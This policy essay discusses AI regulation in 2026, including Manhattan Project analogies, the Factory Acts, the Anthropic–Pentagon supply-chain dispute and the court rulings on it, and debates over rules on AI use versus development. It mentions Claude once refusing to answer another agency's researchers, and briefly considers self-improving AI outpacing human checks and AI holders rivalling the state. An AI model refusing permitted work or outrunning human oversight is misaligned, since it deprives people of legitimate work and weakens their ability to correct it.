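In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority for supplies. It said little about why AGI was like the bomb or how the programme would work.

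Aschenbrenner had described a similar arrangement a few months earlier. He thought the government might deal with AI companies roughly as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not expect it to nationalise them outright. He also thought the leading researchers would move to a secure site. Both proposals are therefore closer to ordinary defence contracting than to the Act of 1946.

The Manhattan Project paid for something that no company was selling. AI companies already have investors and customers, so a government AGI project would mainly add secrecy and the power to pool the companies' chips. It would also be hard to hide, and might provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect from rivals who fear being left behind.

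The US government compares one of its AI programmes to the Manhattan Project, but the programme is an attempt to spread a general-purpose technology through the country's laboratories, not to build AGI. President Trump launched the programme, called the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025, and the order mentions the Manhattan Project in its first lines. It directed the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and to train AI models for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The order itself provided no money and did not take over any AI company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all agreed to take part. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year.

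### How slowly the Factory Acts came

Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. Parliament did not begin to regulate such mills until 1802, and did not appoint inspectors until 1833.

| Year | Main rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in mills work at most 12 hours a day, and not at night | Unpaid local visitors |
| 1819 | No children under 9 in cotton mills; 12 hours for those under 16 | No inspectors |
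| 1833 | No children under 9 in most textile mills; 9 hours for those under 13 | Four paid inspectors |
| 1844 | Guards on dangerous machinery; 12 hours for women | Inspectors |
| 1847 | 10 hours for women and teenagers in textile mills | Inspectors |
| 1867 | Similar rules for many other industries | Inspectors |

Mill owners widely ignored the first two Factory Acts. The later ones worked better, and the textile industry kept growing under them. Parliament had time to learn from these failures because cotton mills did much the same harm in 1833 as in 1802, though the 1833 Act came too late to do much for children who had started work in 1802. If AI changes as much in five years as factories did in fifty, legislators who wait for the evidence will be writing rules for systems that are no longer in use.

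The industrial era also produced rules about the machines themselves. A steamboat's boiler could explode and kill passengers whatever the boat was carrying, so a ban on harmful uses would not have prevented these deaths. Congress required boiler inspections in 1838 and, when this proved too weak, added pressure tests and licences for engineers in 1852. Someone who accepts the industrial comparison can therefore still want the government to inspect how companies build and run AI.

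### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the company's dispute with the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

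Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the military was using the model.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would name the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth named it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

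Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She noted that the government now admitted Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently.

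| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law covers a risk from | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Status in December 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the Washington judges cared about "what Anthropic does, not why". CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this turns an openly stated contract term into a security threat. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency, and they accepted that a refusal during a military operation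 could lead to deaths. Lin had found what seems to be the same episode much less worrying. The Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

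Meanwhile the Pentagon can tell its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but the designation has not crippled it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, the most any company has raised in one.

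Congress could settle the matter. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill for 2027 would stop the government from naming a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. In mid-November Congress had still not agreed on the annual defence bills.

### What follows from Amodei's own comparison

Amodei has compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons when arguing that the United States should not sell the best chips to China. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, turned the comparison against him. Gruber (2026) quotes the main steps of Thompson's argument:

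- Some weapons are so powerful that they limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't treat North Korea the same way.
- If AI becomes that powerful, a company that controls it has a power base that could rival the American military.
- No government will tolerate such a rival. Anthropic must therefore leave decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

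Thompson accepts that today's models are not nearly this powerful. His argument concerns where Amodei says they are heading.

The economist Noah Smith, who considers Amodei a friend, agrees with Thompson. He argues in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion) that a state must be able to defeat any private force on its territory. Otherwise it can't make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs, and he thinks the same reasoning will apply to AI once it is as dangerous as a nuclear bomb.

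On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel first replied to Thompson that AI is closer to industrialisation than to a self-contained weapon. Industrialisation led to chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and governments responded with rules about them. He would likewise ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

His second reply was that the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor. Hegseth had said much the same to Anthropic in February, telling it that he had many other suppliers, and the Pentagon then turned to OpenAI. Patel adds that he would probably have rejected Anthropic's terms too, because an army can't depend on a supplier that may cut it off. He thinks the same would be true if Elon Musk reserved the right to withdraw Starlink from a war that Congress hadn't authorised.

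Patel concedes that a sole developer with an insurmountable lead should not be a private company. But he also doubts that the government would be a better owner, which leaves open who should be in charge. He doesn't expect the problem to arise, because he thinks many companies will compete at every level of the industry.

Smith's essay contains an answer to the second reply. Even if several companies had superintelligence, he writes, each could become a kind of warlord, and the elected government would be weaker than any of them. Competition lets the Pentagon get what it needs without forcing Anthropic to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that the companies together will remain weaker than the state. Patel's argument is strong for the models of 2026, when the companies have no armed forces and depend on the government for permits and court protection. It gets weaker if AI ever lets its owners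 do without those permits and that protection.

Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, defended Anthropic against three charges. The first was hypocrisy, since many of its supporters had spent years asking for more government control of AI. Wiblin replied that how the government uses its control matters. A person can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief takes bribes to open them.

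The second charge was that Anthropic was naive to resist a much stronger opponent. Wiblin thought Thompson had slipped from predicting what governments do to telling people to accept it. He also doubted that fear of a private superweapon explained the Pentagon's behaviour. A government with that fear, he argued, would have made rules for the whole industry and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. The Pentagon instead punished one company and signed a contract with another.

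This is a good answer to anyone who uses Thompson's argument to justify what happened in February. It is a weaker answer to the argument itself, which Wiblin says he partly agrees with, because a government can act for petty reasons now and still have a serious reason to act later.

The third charge was that a company has no right to overrule elected leaders. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said in a statement that a supplier embedded in military systems can't reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". Wiblin answered that citizens of a democracy may refuse to work on projects they oppose. He cited a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use AI however it wants.

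Thayer's worry is a reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and hardly anyone denies that it could. Patel and Wiblin both say so, as does Lin in the ruling. The dispute is over whether the government may also punish a company that refuses to sell on its terms. The nuclear comparison would justify punishment only if Anthropic alone had something the government could not do without.

### Where rules about use work and where they fail

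Rules about how AI is used work best when the harm comes from a visible act and someone can be held responsible for it. If the police wrongly arrest someone because of a face-recognition system, a court can examine the case without knowing how the developer trained the model. Such rules also don't require legislators to predict which models will be dangerous.

Patel also prefers them for fear that a regulator with power over "catastrophic risk" or "threats to national security" could decide that a model which refuses to help with surveillance is itself a threat. The Washington ruling makes this fear more plausible, because the judges found that a law Congress passed to guard against sabotage and malicious tampering also covers an American company with no hostile motive.

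But rules about use need an enforcer who is independent of the user. When the government is the user, a supplier's contract is a poor substitute, especially if the supplier can't see what the model is doing. Anthropic's limits, like the Factory Act of 1802, lacked an independent enforcer. Limits on military AI would need inspectors like those created in 1833, but with access to classified systems and the right to report to Congress or a court.

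Some dangers also arise before anyone breaks a rule. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies seriously threatened the cryptography that protects confidential information. 444's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had independently found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Nobody had misused the models or the results, but a thief could have done great damage with them, and a law against hacking would have applied only after the theft.

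Much of the work on such weaknesses is the same whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. The American group of 1946 had the same difficulty with uranium plants. A rule that bans attacks rightly allows this work, but it does not cover how securely a company must guard the results.

Self-improving AI is the clearest case. If a company's models began to design better models faster than people could check them, the danger would develop inside the company before any customer used the product. No sensible law would make trying to improve one's own product a forbidden use. A government worried about this would need rules about how companies train and run their models, closer to boiler inspections than to the Factory Acts' limits on working hours.

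Smith also worries that AI agents may give everyone access to dangerous weapons. He imagines an angry teenager who gets an agent to design a virus and order it from a laboratory. This is already illegal, but punishing the teenager afterwards would be little comfort. Smith suspects that governments don't regulate agents as weapons because nobody has yet used one in a terrible attack, though he also sees that strict controls would sacrifice huge economic benefits, as a ban on cars would. His two worries call for different policies. Taking control of Anthropic would stop Amodei from becoming too powerful, but the teenager could still download an open-weight model.

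### Resilience and the attacks that outrun it

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, oppose trying to limit who has powerful AI. As computing gets cheaper and methods spread, more people can build any given model, so a government trying to stop them would have to watch more people. Concentrating AI in a few approved companies would also mean that one failure or theft could affect everyone.

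They would rather make society resilient to attacks by people who have AI. A request to a model for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but the recipient's email system can look for suspicious links and senders. Companies can use AI to find the flaws in their own software before attackers do. Laboratories that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous viruses, which might stop Smith's teenager whatever model he used. Many of these defences would be useful even if AI progressed much more slowly than its developers expect.

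The trouble is that some attacks are faster than the defence. Suppose that a new virus starts with one person and infections double every three days. Without any limit on its spread, the number of cases after 99 days would be:

2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion

That is more than the world's population. Real epidemics slow down long before this, as people stay at home or become immune. But the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to win approval, and health organisations hope to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic. Even a vaccine approved in 100 days would come too late to stop a virus that spreads this fast. Protection would have to come mostly from defences already in place, such as DNA screening, stocks of masks and clean air in buildings.

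Cryptography has a similar problem. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded to the December warning by urging organisations with valuable data to move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Its earlier timetable had given them until 2035 to finish. Attackers can also copy encrypted files today and read them once they can break the encryption, so upgrading later doesn't protect files they have already taken.

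In the same episode, resilience and limited access worked together. The NSA said there was no immediate, widespread threat, and eight large AI companies signed a letter calling for stronger encryption. Defenders got this warning because the companies that found the weaknesses had not yet released the models. If the models had been open from the start, attackers could have begun looking for weaknesses at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a limit on access can't last, because open-weight models follow within months. But even a few months can be valuable if governments and companies use them to repair what the new models can break.

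### A delay of six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei may extend the delay if the safety work is not good enough by then. The company had found more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved more than 100 specialists to security work. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next.

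The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. Anthropic continues its smaller experiments during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. The competition that lets the Pentagon do without Anthropic also makes it hard for Anthropic to slow AI down alone. Patel similarly argues that a company that adopts safety measures falls behind unless its competitors adopt them too.

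Despite this estimate, a six-week delay for security work could protect a lead of several months if the work prevented a rival from stealing the next model. But this benefit depends on how well Anthropic uses the time, which outsiders can't easily judge.

Amodei has called for laws requiring independent safety audits and pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, because one company can't impose these measures on the others. The rules would apply to building AI rather than using it, and would give officials some of the discretion that Patel fears. A fixed pause is harder to abuse than a power to stop any model that seems dangerous, although someone still has to decide what counts as a new generation.

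An American law would not bind China. Amodei puts the usual American lead at 6 to 12 months. If every pause delayed American developers by its full length and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three model generations and a twelve-month lead after four to six. The lead might last longer, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. To keep pausing after the lead was gone without falling behind, the United States would need an agreement with China that let each side check the other's compliance.
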